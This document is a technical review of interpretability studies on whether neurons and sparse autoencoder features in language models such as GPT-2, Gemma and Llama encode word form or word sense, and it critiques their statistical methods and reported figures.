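The usual remedy is to shuffle the sense labels many times and count how many neurons pass each time. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, ran a similar check on neurons that respond to elements of Python code, such as loops, using 720 prompts in each set. For all 31 elements tested, the measured response was at least seven times the 95th percentile of responses with shuffled labels. Ait Hou and Hwa report no shuffled-label baseline.

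Findings about sense-blind neurons also need a baseline. To find neurons that track word form without sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa gave each neuron two scores for each word. *Consistency* is 1 minus the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation across all sentences containing the word, divided by the mean. *Specificity* is Cohen's d between the neuron's activations on that word and on other words. They ranked neurons by the product of the two scores and called the top-ranked ones form detectors. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

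With ten sentences per sense, only about 72% of neurons with no sense preference would score below 0.5 by chance, so the 67.3% is close to what one would see if hardly any form detectors had a sense preference. But most other neurons might score just as low. Ait Hou and Hwa don't give the share of sense-blind neurons in the whole layer, so we can't tell whether form detectors are unusual.

The ranking also removes some sense-selective neurons before the comparison starts. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 for every lender and at 0 for every riverside, with equal numbers of each. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so its consistency is zero and it can't be a form detector. A neuron with a milder preference can still qualify. If it averages 1.14 for lenders and 0.86 for riversides, with a spread of 0.14 within each sense, its d is 2 and its consistency is still 0.8. The overlap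 between form detectors and sense-blind neurons is therefore partly a result of how form detectors are defined.

Ait Hou and Hwa examined neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic and found that about 57% of the input pairs that activate them share a word. That calculation used only ambiguous words as inputs, which makes such pairs far more common than in ordinary text, and they say that 57% isn't a general rate. When they corrected the polysemanticity scores for form detectors, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers, lost the label. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the top 50 form detectors for each word, but the measured effect of shared word form still falls far short of explaining most polysemantic neurons.

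### Reading the sense from groups of neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa next trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. They used logistic regression and tested it on each sentence after training it on all the others.

| Neurons given to the probe | Accuracy on the sense | Accuracy on the word |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% | about 85% |
| Random | 68.9% | about 85% |
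| Sense-blind | 41.9% | about 85% |

They describe 41.9% as near chance and conclude that sense-blind neurons encode form but not sense. However, random guessing between two equally common senses would score 50%, and the testing method is a likely reason the result is lower. Suppose "bank" has ten sentences for each of two senses, lender and riverside. Leaving out one lender sentence for testing leaves nine lender sentences and ten riverside sentences for training. A probe that finds no signal will lean towards the more common label, riverside, and get the lender sentence wrong. The same happens in reverse when a riverside sentence is left out, so a probe with no information would score close to 0%.

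Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, demonstrated this on random data, where an unbiased test should give an AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.23. The effect is larger for models whose predictions stay close to the average of their training labels, and Ait Hou and Hwa used a strong penalty, which pushes a probe's predictions toward that average. Their probe could therefore score 41.9% even if its input contained a fair amount of information about the sense.

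The last column of the table is a problem for the other half of their conclusion. Neither sense-blind nor sense-selective neurons were better than random ones at identifying the word. Word identity seems to be spread across the whole layer, which fits the overlap results but gives no reason to think that sense-blind neurons specialize in word form.

The probe's result also depends on which sentences were used to pick the neurons. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes circular analysis, the use of the same data both to select what to measure and to measure it. If a sentence helped decide which neurons count as sense-selective, holding it out of the probe's training doesn't remove the circularity. With 5 sentences per sense, about 41 neurons in a GPT-2 layer would separate the senses by chance, and a probe given those 41 would do very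 well on the sentences used to select them.

Ait Hou and Hwa mention held-out sentences for only one experiment, which measures the model's accuracy after they remove neurons. They don't mention a separate set of sentences for choosing the neurons used in the probes. If they chose and tested those neurons on the same sentences, the 91.1% may be too high and the 41.9% too low.

Their experiment on word sense disambiguation, the task of picking a word's sense in context, is a useful comparison because it uses more data. They trained a classifier for each of the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20, this time splitting the sentences into five parts and testing on each in turn. In GPT-2, classifiers using the most sense-selective quarter of neurons were 89.8% accurate, 1.5 points better than those using all neurons (88.3%). Classifiers using sense-blind neurons were 83.6% accurate.

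The sense-blind neurons did surprisingly well here. Part of their 83.6% may come from unbalanced words such as "bank", where always guessing the word's most common sense already scores well. Another part may come from adding up weak signals. If 100 independent neurons each have a d of 0.3, all of them count as sense-blind, but the best weighted sum of their activations has a d of $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$, which is enough to pick the right sense about 93% of the time. Real neurons aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a group of neurons can clearly carry the sense even if no single neuron visibly does.

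### Removing neurons and editing facts

Probes show what information the activations contain, but a model may not use all of it. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore mean-ablated chosen neurons, replacing their activations with their average over the dataset, and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group. In the table, specificity is the difference between the perplexity changes for the two senses.

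| Neurons removed | Specificity | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

As expected, removing neurons selective for one sense mostly hurts that sense. Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective neurons are 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ones. That figure matches the average of the first two specificities, 1.59, divided by 0.24, and sense B accounts for most of it. For sense A alone, the ratio is under 3 compared with sense-blind neurons and about 2 compared with random ones.

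Removing random neurons also made the model better at sense-A sentences by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 from removing the neurons selective for that sense. The table has no error bars, so the sense-A result could easily be noise, though the sense-B result is harder to dismiss.

The better evidence is the experiment with held-out sentences, which tested whether the model gave more probability to words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" or "river" for "bank". GPT-2 did so 73% of the time. Removing sense-selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, and removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one. So some neurons matter more for sense than others. The contrast may fade as models grow. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the same number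 of other neurons. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

The last application is model editing. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes what a model predicts after a given phrase by altering one MLP weight matrix. Ait Hou and Hwa used it to change the prediction for one sense of a word and measured how much this disturbed the other sense. Ordinary edits scored 0.519 for selectivity, edits limited to sense-selective neurons 0.540, and edits limited to sense-blind neurons 0.512. The difference between the first two is statistically significant ($p = 0.002$) but small. They didn't try edits limited to a random group of neurons, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from choosing sense-selective neurons and how much from editing fewer neurons.

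### A subspace for word form

Even if word identity is spread over many neurons, it might lie along a few directions in activation space. Ait Hou and Hwa looked for such directions using 62 words that have synonyms. For each word, they subtracted the synonym's average activation from the word's own, which should cancel the shared meaning and leave the difference in form. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and removed the top directions from the activations. They call the space spanned by these top directions the lexical identity subspace.

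| Model | Directions removed | PS − SYN | $R_{\text{lex}}$ | Printed change in PS | Printed change in SYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | | |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | +0.019 | −0.054 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | +0.031 | −0.116 |
| Pythia-1B | 0 | 0.097 | 0.59 | | |
| Pythia-1B | 20 | 0.033 | 0.29 | +0.025 | −0.040 |
| Pythia-1B | 50 | −0.032 | below 0 | +0.037 | −0.092 |

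The last two columns can't be right as printed. If PS rose by 0.019 and SYN fell by 0.054, the gap between them would widen from 0.119 to 0.192, but the table shows it shrinking to 0.047. Reversing both signs gives a gap of 0.046, and doing the same in the other three rows with directions removed also matches the printed gaps to within 0.001. The reversed signs also make more sense, because deleting word form should make two uses of "bank" less alike and "bank" and "lender" more alike. But Ait Hou and Hwa offer an explanation for the printed signs, so the mistake extends beyond the table.

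They also state that removing 20 directions shrinks the gap by 37% to 51%, but those figures are the reductions in $R_{\text{lex}}$. The gap itself shrinks by about 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B, so the error understates the result. The starting value for GPT-2 is also puzzling, because they give its average $R_{\text{lex}}$ across layers as 0.65, while their layer-by-layer values average 0.48. Using only 62 words may explain the difference, but they don't comment on it.

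The more serious doubt is that removing the directions may raise SYN automatically. The differences between 62 words and their synonyms span at most 62 dimensions, so removing the top 50 deletes most of what separates them. If SYN is then measured on the same words, it has to go up. A convincing test would build the subspace from some words and measure the gap on others, but Ait Hou and Hwa don't report one.

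They have some evidence that the subspace isn't specific to those 62 words. They built a second version from 393 pairs of words with similar embeddings, without using WordNet, and its overlap with the first was 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 for random directions. That's well above chance, but the two subspaces are still mostly different.

### Other neurons for words and meanings

Much of the doubt so far is about which neurons track word form, and older work has clearer examples. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so its neurons are exactly zero when inactive. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time that one of a few tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity.

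All 5,351 token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter model, roughly 0.2% of its neurons, are in the first half of the network. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Other neurons detect particular sequences of two or three tokens.

For over 80% of the token detectors, the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream points away from the token that triggered it. For example, the "school" neuron makes "girl" and "district" more likely as the next token and "school" less likely. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model deleting the current word's identity after using it. If GPT-2 does something similar, that might be one reason its $R_{\text{lex}}$ falls with depth.

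Voita and colleagues recorded only whether a neuron was active, which would not have shown whether a token detector for "bank" fired more strongly for one of the word's senses.

Other neurons respond to something broader than a single word. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes both kinds in one model, among the neurons that help it make verbs agree with their subjects. One responds to the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can". Another fires before forms of the verb "be", whatever language the text is in.

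*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about meaning. Nordfors looked for neurons in Qwen3.8-27B that encode abstract patterns, such as a tipping point, separately from a text's topic and language. Nordfors silenced a set of neurons and asked the model to name both the pattern and the subject of a passage. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model named a different pattern but usually still recognised the subject in the examples shown. Silencing the topic neurons had the opposite effect. The same tipping-point neurons worked on passages about ecology, politics and cell biology, and a set for another pattern, spontaneous synchronization, also worked on Chinese and Japanese text.

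This shows that groups of neurons can affect a meaning across many wordings, but it's weak evidence of a clean separation. Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model, and Nordfors finds that most single neurons respond to a mixture of patterns, topics and languages. The published examples are a selection, and Nordfors acknowledges that silencing a pattern didn't always leave the topic intact. Some of the successes are also judged generously. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model described a passage on the collapse of ecosystems as "Ecological Nonsense", which counts as leaving the topic intact. Nordfors doesn't disclose how the sets were found, so nobody can check whether the neurons were selected soundly.

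Wilam compared form and role more directly, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model for writing code called OpenCoder. In Python, "for" can start a loop or form part of a comprehension, which builds a list in one line. For each use, Wilam took the 5% of neurons that responded most. The two sets overlapped by about 0.26. Chance would give 0.05, and repeating the measurement on new prompts gave 0.87. The model also has two tokens for the "for" that starts a loop, depending on whether the line is indented. The overlap between those was 0.49, so two tokens in the same role shared more neurons than one word in two roles.

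That appears to contradict Ait Hou and Hwa's finding, but the two studies measured different things. Before ranking the neurons, Wilam subtracted their response to the same token in other settings, such as inside a comment, which removes much of the overlap due to the word itself. The comparison prompts for loops also include comprehensions, which pushes the two sets further apart. A network could produce both results if word form dominates its total activation but what remains after subtracting the word's contribution depends mainly on the word's role.

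## Finding the features that stand for a single word

Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments leave it unclear which neurons, if any, specialise in word form. Candidates are easier to find among SAE features, because many fire almost only on one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six language models for these single-word features, then deleted the ones they found to see what changed.

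They call a feature single-token if one word and its variants dominate its activation. Such a feature should not activate on the second sentence of a SYN or CL pair, which has a different word. Word-identity and word-sense features would both behave this way, so the search can only produce candidates for either kind.

### Two ways to detect them

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs, lists the tokens that activate each feature most strongly. Cho and colleagues took the top 20 for each feature and computed two numbers:

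$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{\text{slots filled by the most common word}}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations. Purity ignores capitalization and leading spaces, and in practice also groups words with the same stem. A feature passes if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a whole word. GPT-2's tokens include the space before a word, so a token counts as a whole word if it starts with a space.

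Suppose a feature fires at 10 on " bank" and at 6.5 on its next-strongest token, " Bank", and 14 of its 20 slots hold some form of "bank". Its gap is $(10 - 6.5)/10 = 0.35$ and its purity is $14/20 = 0.7$. Its top token also starts with a space, so the feature passes all three rules. A real example from GPT-2 small is a feature for "follow", which has a gap of 0.40 and a purity of 1.00 and also fires on "follows", "followed" and "following".

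The formulas don't make clear whether the 20 slots hold separate occurrences or distinct tokens. If they hold occurrences, a feature that fires equally strongly on every "bank" has a gap near zero and fails, although the search is meant to find such features. If they hold distinct tokens, a name like "Manhattan" has too few spellings to fill 12 of them. Probably the gap compares distinct tokens and purity counts occurrences. The printed purity values don't show whether this is right, because most, such as 0.87 for "Manhattan", aren't multiples of 1/20.

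Grouping by stem also makes "single-token" a loose description. The top tokens for the "Parks" feature include "parking", which has the same stem but a different meaning, and "Recreation", which is related only in meaning.

The second detector compares each feature's decoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, without using activations. It measures cosine similarity and computes the gap between the two highest values. A feature qualifies if its gap is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest cosine similarity is above 0.2. Cho and colleagues used this detector for their deletion experiments because the first one finds almost no features in some SAEs.

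### How many features qualify

With the first detector, Cho and colleagues found 364 single-token features across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. They report this as 1.48%, but they divided by the width of one layer (24,576). The share of all 294,912 features is about 0.12%.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole word required | Features | Share of one layer's width | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
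| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.43% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.43% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The whole-word rule alone removes over 90% of the candidates. The count also depends on the length of the token list. With the same thresholds, a later export of only the top 10 tokens yielded 164 features. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, which is about 300 times higher than 0.12%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows that a count of "word features" means little without a definition of the term.

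Of the 364 features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Cho and colleagues attribute this to layer 0 encoding the token's identity before attention moves information between positions. In these SAEs, layer 0 is the residual stream before the first attention block, so the vector at "bank" contains only the token's embedding and its position. No feature there can distinguish the lender from the riverside. Even so, only 1.35% of layer 0's features meet the three rules, which suggests that the rules are strict or that most of these features cover several tokens.

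Words with their own feature tend to be moderately common. Two thirds of the single-token features in layer 0 are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, compared with 27% of the other features.

For larger models, the number of single-word features found depends heavily on the detector. The table uses two families of public SAEs: GemmaScope, which Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models, and LlamaScope, trained on Llama models. The counts in the third column are calculated from the published percentages, which again use one layer's width as the denominator.

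| Model and SAE family | Features in all layers | Found by activations | Found by decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 425,984 | about 77 (0.47% of one layer) | 2,626 (0.62% of all) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 688,128 | about 23 (0.14% of one layer) | 3,759 (0.55% of all) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 1,048,576 | almost none | 2,872 (0.27% of all) |

Cho and colleagues conclude from the activation figures that single-token features become rarer as models grow, and that GemmaScope has 46 times as many as LlamaScope at similar model size. The 46-fold ratio would fit 23 features in a layer-width of 16,384 against one in 32,768, and such small counts are a weak basis for a ratio. They also explain that converting LlamaScope from TopK to JumpReLU changes its activations, so the activation detector may miss features that are there. With the decoder detector, the gap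 between the families falls to a factor of two.

The problem with the decoder detector is that it can never select more than 1% of a layer's features, or 163 out of 16,384. Cho and colleagues compared SAEs of several designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that most of those with 16,384 features had between 150 and 162 single-token features. They conclude that the activation function hardly matters at that depth, but the counts are similar because nearly all the designs were close to the detector's limit.

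### What deleting a feature does

To test whether these features matter to the model, Cho and colleagues subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active:

$$x \rightarrow x - f_i\,d_i$$

They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's own word. A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. As a control, they deleted other features from the same SAE with a similar average activation. The logit fell significantly more for single-token features than for the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. Of the 30 layers without a significant effect, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B.

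The effects are consistent but often tiny. For GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the median change was −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the word by about a quarter of a percent. For LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%.

The drop in the word's own logit is also a slightly odd thing to measure. At the position of "bank", the model is predicting the next token, so the logit for "bank" there is its score for the word appearing twice in a row. Some drop is nearly inevitable. For 89% of single-token features found by activations in GPT-2, the decoder direction points more towards the output direction of the feature's own word than towards any other word's. Subtracting such a direction lowers that word's score directly, whatever the rest of the network does.

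To test whether closeness to a word's embedding explains the effect, Cho and colleagues deleted the features whose directions were closest to that embedding but which were not single-token features. Deleting single-token features still did more damage in eight of the nine layers tested. However, close matches were scarce. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the nearest alternatives produced an average drop of 1.32, against 1.91 for the single-token features. Closeness to the embedding seems to explain a good part of the effect in that layer, though probably not all of it.

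The kind of damage depends on the layer where the deletion is made. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, deletions in the first quarter of the layers lowered the word's final logit by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.262 in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues also measured disruption in the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict at that point. Early deletions caused about seven times as much of this disruption as late ones. This may be because an early change passes through many layers that can spread it but also repair it, while a late change goes almost straight to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in the final logit doesn't grow with depth in the same way. The largest average drop, 1.83, is in layer 1, and some of the smallest are in the last few layers.

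Cho and colleagues' main claim is that a feature's importance depends on the SAE family. With GemmaScope and a set of BatchTopK SAEs, deleting features at one layer significantly disrupted at least one later layer for 92% or more of the starting layers. With LlamaScope, the figure was 31% to 34%. They also measured the word's rank among all possible predictions at the layer where the features were deleted. Its rank stayed within twice the original 96% to 98% of the time with LlamaScope, compared with 62% to 71% with GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models. They conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, with other features compensating for the missing one.

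There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the difference could come from the models. Cho and colleagues describe the contrast as one on the same base model, but they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other two families only on Gemma. Second, the supposedly redundant features of Llama-3.1-8B had by far the largest median effect on the word's final logit. A word's logit can fall a lot without changing the word's rank if it started well ahead.

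The comparisons within Gemma are more informative. For 627 pairs of features that represent the same token in the same layer, BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than GemmaScope features did, but the word kept its rank about equally often (67.5% and 65.6%). In a separate test that varied only the activation function, JumpReLU features did more damage than TopK features as measured by rank, but TopK features did as much damage or more as measured by logit. These results are good evidence that the choice of SAE matters even for one word in one model, but not that one family of SAEs consistently does more damage than another. Claims about neurons that rely on one SAE are uncertain for the same reason.

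Some of the pairs also show that a feature's description is an unreliable guide to whether it represents form or meaning. For the token "operatorname", a command in mathematical typesetting, Neuronpedia describes the GemmaScope feature as "mathematical operators and functions" and the BatchTopK feature as "the string operatorname". Both features correspond to the same token, but going by the descriptions, the first would be classified as meaning and the second as form.

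### Which sense the top examples come from

None of Cho and colleagues' tests compares a word's senses, so a feature that fires on "bank" only in financial contexts can pass them as easily as one that fires on every "bank". Reading the top examples won't reliably reveal the difference, because one sense is often rare. For instance, only about 4% of the CoarseWSD-20 training sentences for "bank" are about riversides. If a feature treats both senses alike, its 20 strongest examples are in effect a random draw, and more than 40% of such draws contain no riverside examples. Finding 20 financial examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature is specific to that sense, and a conclusive test needs sentences chosen to cover both senses.

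Deliberately varying the prompt resolves some other ambiguities. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) worked with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a model's MLP blocks. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in Gemma-2-2B peaked on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On other prompts, it also fired on "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital". It therefore seems to help the model produce the word "capital" rather than recognise "is".

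Their method also finds features that peak on the same content word across several prompts, which is a better test than one list of strong examples. But the prompts vary only the facts and the phrasing, while the word keeps the same sense. In all the published prompts for the "capital" feature, the word means a seat of government, so we can't tell from them whether the feature also responds to the capital a company raises.

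### When a word's feature takes over from a general one

A feature can also have gaps that no list of its top examples will reveal. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found such a gap while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents spelling (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One GemmaScope feature in layer 3 fires on most tokens that start with S and identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on " short". A different feature, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

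The model still has the information that "short" starts with S, and the word's own feature now carries it. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S" in the model's activations. The "short" feature's decoder had a cosine of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much along that direction. Deleting the "short" feature badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter, but deleting only the part that didn't point along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

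In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to fire on a word because a more specific feature already carries the same information. The penalty on active features causes this whenever one thing always implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so one feature that combines "short" with "starts with S" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, as with a word and its sense. Other words still require the general feature, so the dictionary keeps one that fires for "starts with S, except short".

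Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four synthetic features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. When they made one feature occur only together with a second, more general feature, the SAE latent for the general feature did not activate whenever the specific feature was present.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, they looked for words where every feature for a letter was silent, though the probe still identified the letter correctly. They counted a case if one other feature pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction and mattered far more than any other to the model's answer:

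$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed cases}}{\text{words the probe gets right}}$$

Every SAE the researchers tested showed some absorption, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure an underestimate because it misses general features that fire weakly and cases where several features share the absorbed direction.

The same thing could happen with meaning. "Lender" nearly always implies a financial institution, so a feature for the word "lender" could absorb that meaning. A general feature for financial institutions would then fire on "bank" but not on "lender", and a comparison of activations would wrongly suggest that the two words share no meaning feature. Comparing decoder directions as well would help catch this. A feature for "bank" in all its senses is less likely to absorb the financial meaning, because it would then add that meaning even where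 "bank" means a riverside, but a feature for only the financial sense of "bank" could absorb it without this error.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to meaning, from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

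Their remedy is to train nested dictionaries together. The first few features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group has to do the same, and so on. A general feature in the first group therefore has to stay active on "Lily" even if a specialised feature outside the group also represents it. In tests on synthetic data, this kept the general features active when the specific ones were, but reconstruction on real models was slightly worse.

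In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the absorption measure to partial and shared absorption and found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best among seven designs. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 also use a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). If Cho and colleagues tested these SAEs on Gemma-3-1B, the Matryoshka loss might be one reason why the SAEs had significant effects in only 9 of the model's 26 layers, though the other SAEs tested on the model also had weaker results than on Gemma-2-2B. Researchers are still working on absorption, for example by arranging dictionaries explicitly as hierarchies, as in *Tree SAE* (2026).

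The term has also acquired a nearly opposite use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to specific features that collapse into a general one, as when "apple", "banana" and "pear" all become "fruit". They compare the cost of the two solutions when $k$ of the specific things are present at once. If each has its own component of size $\alpha$ and every active feature costs $\lambda$, one general feature is cheaper when

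$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

There is no such threshold when $k = 1$, because one general feature saves nothing over one specific feature and reconstructs the vector less well. A token position holds only one word, so this theory gives no reason to expect word features to collapse. Absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, can happen with only one word present, so it is the more relevant problem here.

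### Word features in untrained networks

Using an SAE, Bricken and colleagues found single-token features in a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They then scored how well a language model's description of each feature identified the tokens that activated it.

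In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. In the smallest model, features from the trained network scored better. In a separate control, a trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so no word had a consistent embedding, and the features scored close to chance. An SAE can evidently find describable features in a network with random weights, as long as each word has the same embedding every time.

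Part of the explanation is that multiplying by a random matrix preserves sparse structure. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which combines new directions using the same sparse coefficients $z$. An SAE can find the new directions as easily as the old ones. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks with a nonlinearity make their outputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

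The random networks' features were simpler, though. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and from this the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers fired on more varied tokens. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

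One feature from layer 12 of an untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers". Its three strongest examples are about tennis coaches, devices for practising medical procedures, and running shoes, with activations of 13.1, 13.1 and 13.0. Another fires almost equally on "papers" whether the word means abrasive sheets, written work or vehicle documents. In these examples, both behave just like word-identity features, even though the network has learned nothing. The automatic description of the "trainers" feature still begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others", a meaning the feature can't have.

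Giving each word a fixed vector produces, by default, features that fire for one word in all its senses, even in a large model with many layers. Cho and colleagues searched only trained models, so we don't know how many of their single-token features would also appear in a model with random weights. Evidence of learning would have to come from features that a random model lacks, such as ones that respond to a single sense of a word or to several words with the same meaning.

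Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on normal models but kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This is only limited evidence against SAEs, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something unrelated to that point, which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the directions were fixed, a JumpReLU SAE explained only 58% of the variance in the activations, down from 85%.

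Their test on synthetic data gives more reason to worry that SAEs miss rare meanings. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions, some far more frequent than others, and trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If SAEs on language models behave similarly, a dictionary could easily have a feature for the word "bank" and one for its common meaning, a lender, but none for its rarer meaning, a riverside, even if the model represents all three.

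## Testing whether features tell a word's senses apart

A feature that fires on "bank" might fire for lenders, for riversides or for both. Two studies test this with sentences in which the word's sense is labelled. In PS-Eval, Minegishi and colleagues compare the strongest feature at an ambiguous word in two sentences. Ait Hou and Hwa count how many of the features active for a word fire regardless of its sense. Both find many features that don't separate senses. But PS-Eval uses only one feature per sentence, and Ait Hou and Hwa give no baseline for their count, so neither study shows how well an autoencoder's features as a whole separate form from sense.

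### How PS-Eval works

Minegishi and colleagues took 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context (WiC), half using the target word in the same sense and half in different senses. They kept only target words that are a single token in GPT-2 small. Each input follows a template with one slot for the sentence and another for the target word, and they read the SAE's features at the word in that slot. The word's slot probably comes after the sentence. If so, the model has already processed the whole context, including any clues that follow the word in the sentence, but the test measures an artificial mention of the word rather than its ordinary use.

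For each pair, they check whether the strongest feature is the same in both sentences:

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | true positive | false positive |
| Different strongest features | false negative | true negative |

Recall is the share of same-sense pairs whose strongest features match, and specificity is the share of different-sense pairs whose strongest features differ. Since the two kinds of pair are equally common, accuracy is their average. Guessing scores 50%. A realistic ceiling is nearer 80% than 100%, because people agree with WiC's labels only about 80% of the time.

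### What the strongest feature represents

To see what a feature represents, Minegishi and colleagues multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output matrix and listed the tokens whose scores it raises most. Their main example is the word "space". In a sentence about astronauts in outer space, the strongest feature raises the scores of "flight", "plane", "shuttle" and "gravity". In "The space between his teeth", a different feature is strongest, and it raises the scores of "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The two features seem to represent different senses, although "shuttle" is on both lists.

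Minegishi and colleagues' example for "ball" is less convincing. One sentence is about a dance, and its strongest feature raises "oons", "istics", "antine" and "park", which complete "balloons", "ballistics", "Ballantine" and "ballpark". The feature seems to track the letters "ball" at the start of a longer word. The researchers take "park" as a sign of the social gathering, but a ballpark is a sports ground. In the other sentence, a ball rolls into a pocket, and the strongest feature raises "handler" and "player", which fit the sporting sense. PS-Eval counts this pair as a success because the two features differ, though only one appears to represent a sense.

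### Width, layer and component

Most of the SAEs in the study are ones that Minegishi and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose with the width of the dictionary:

| Features | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 12,288 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 24,576 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 49,152 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 98,304 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

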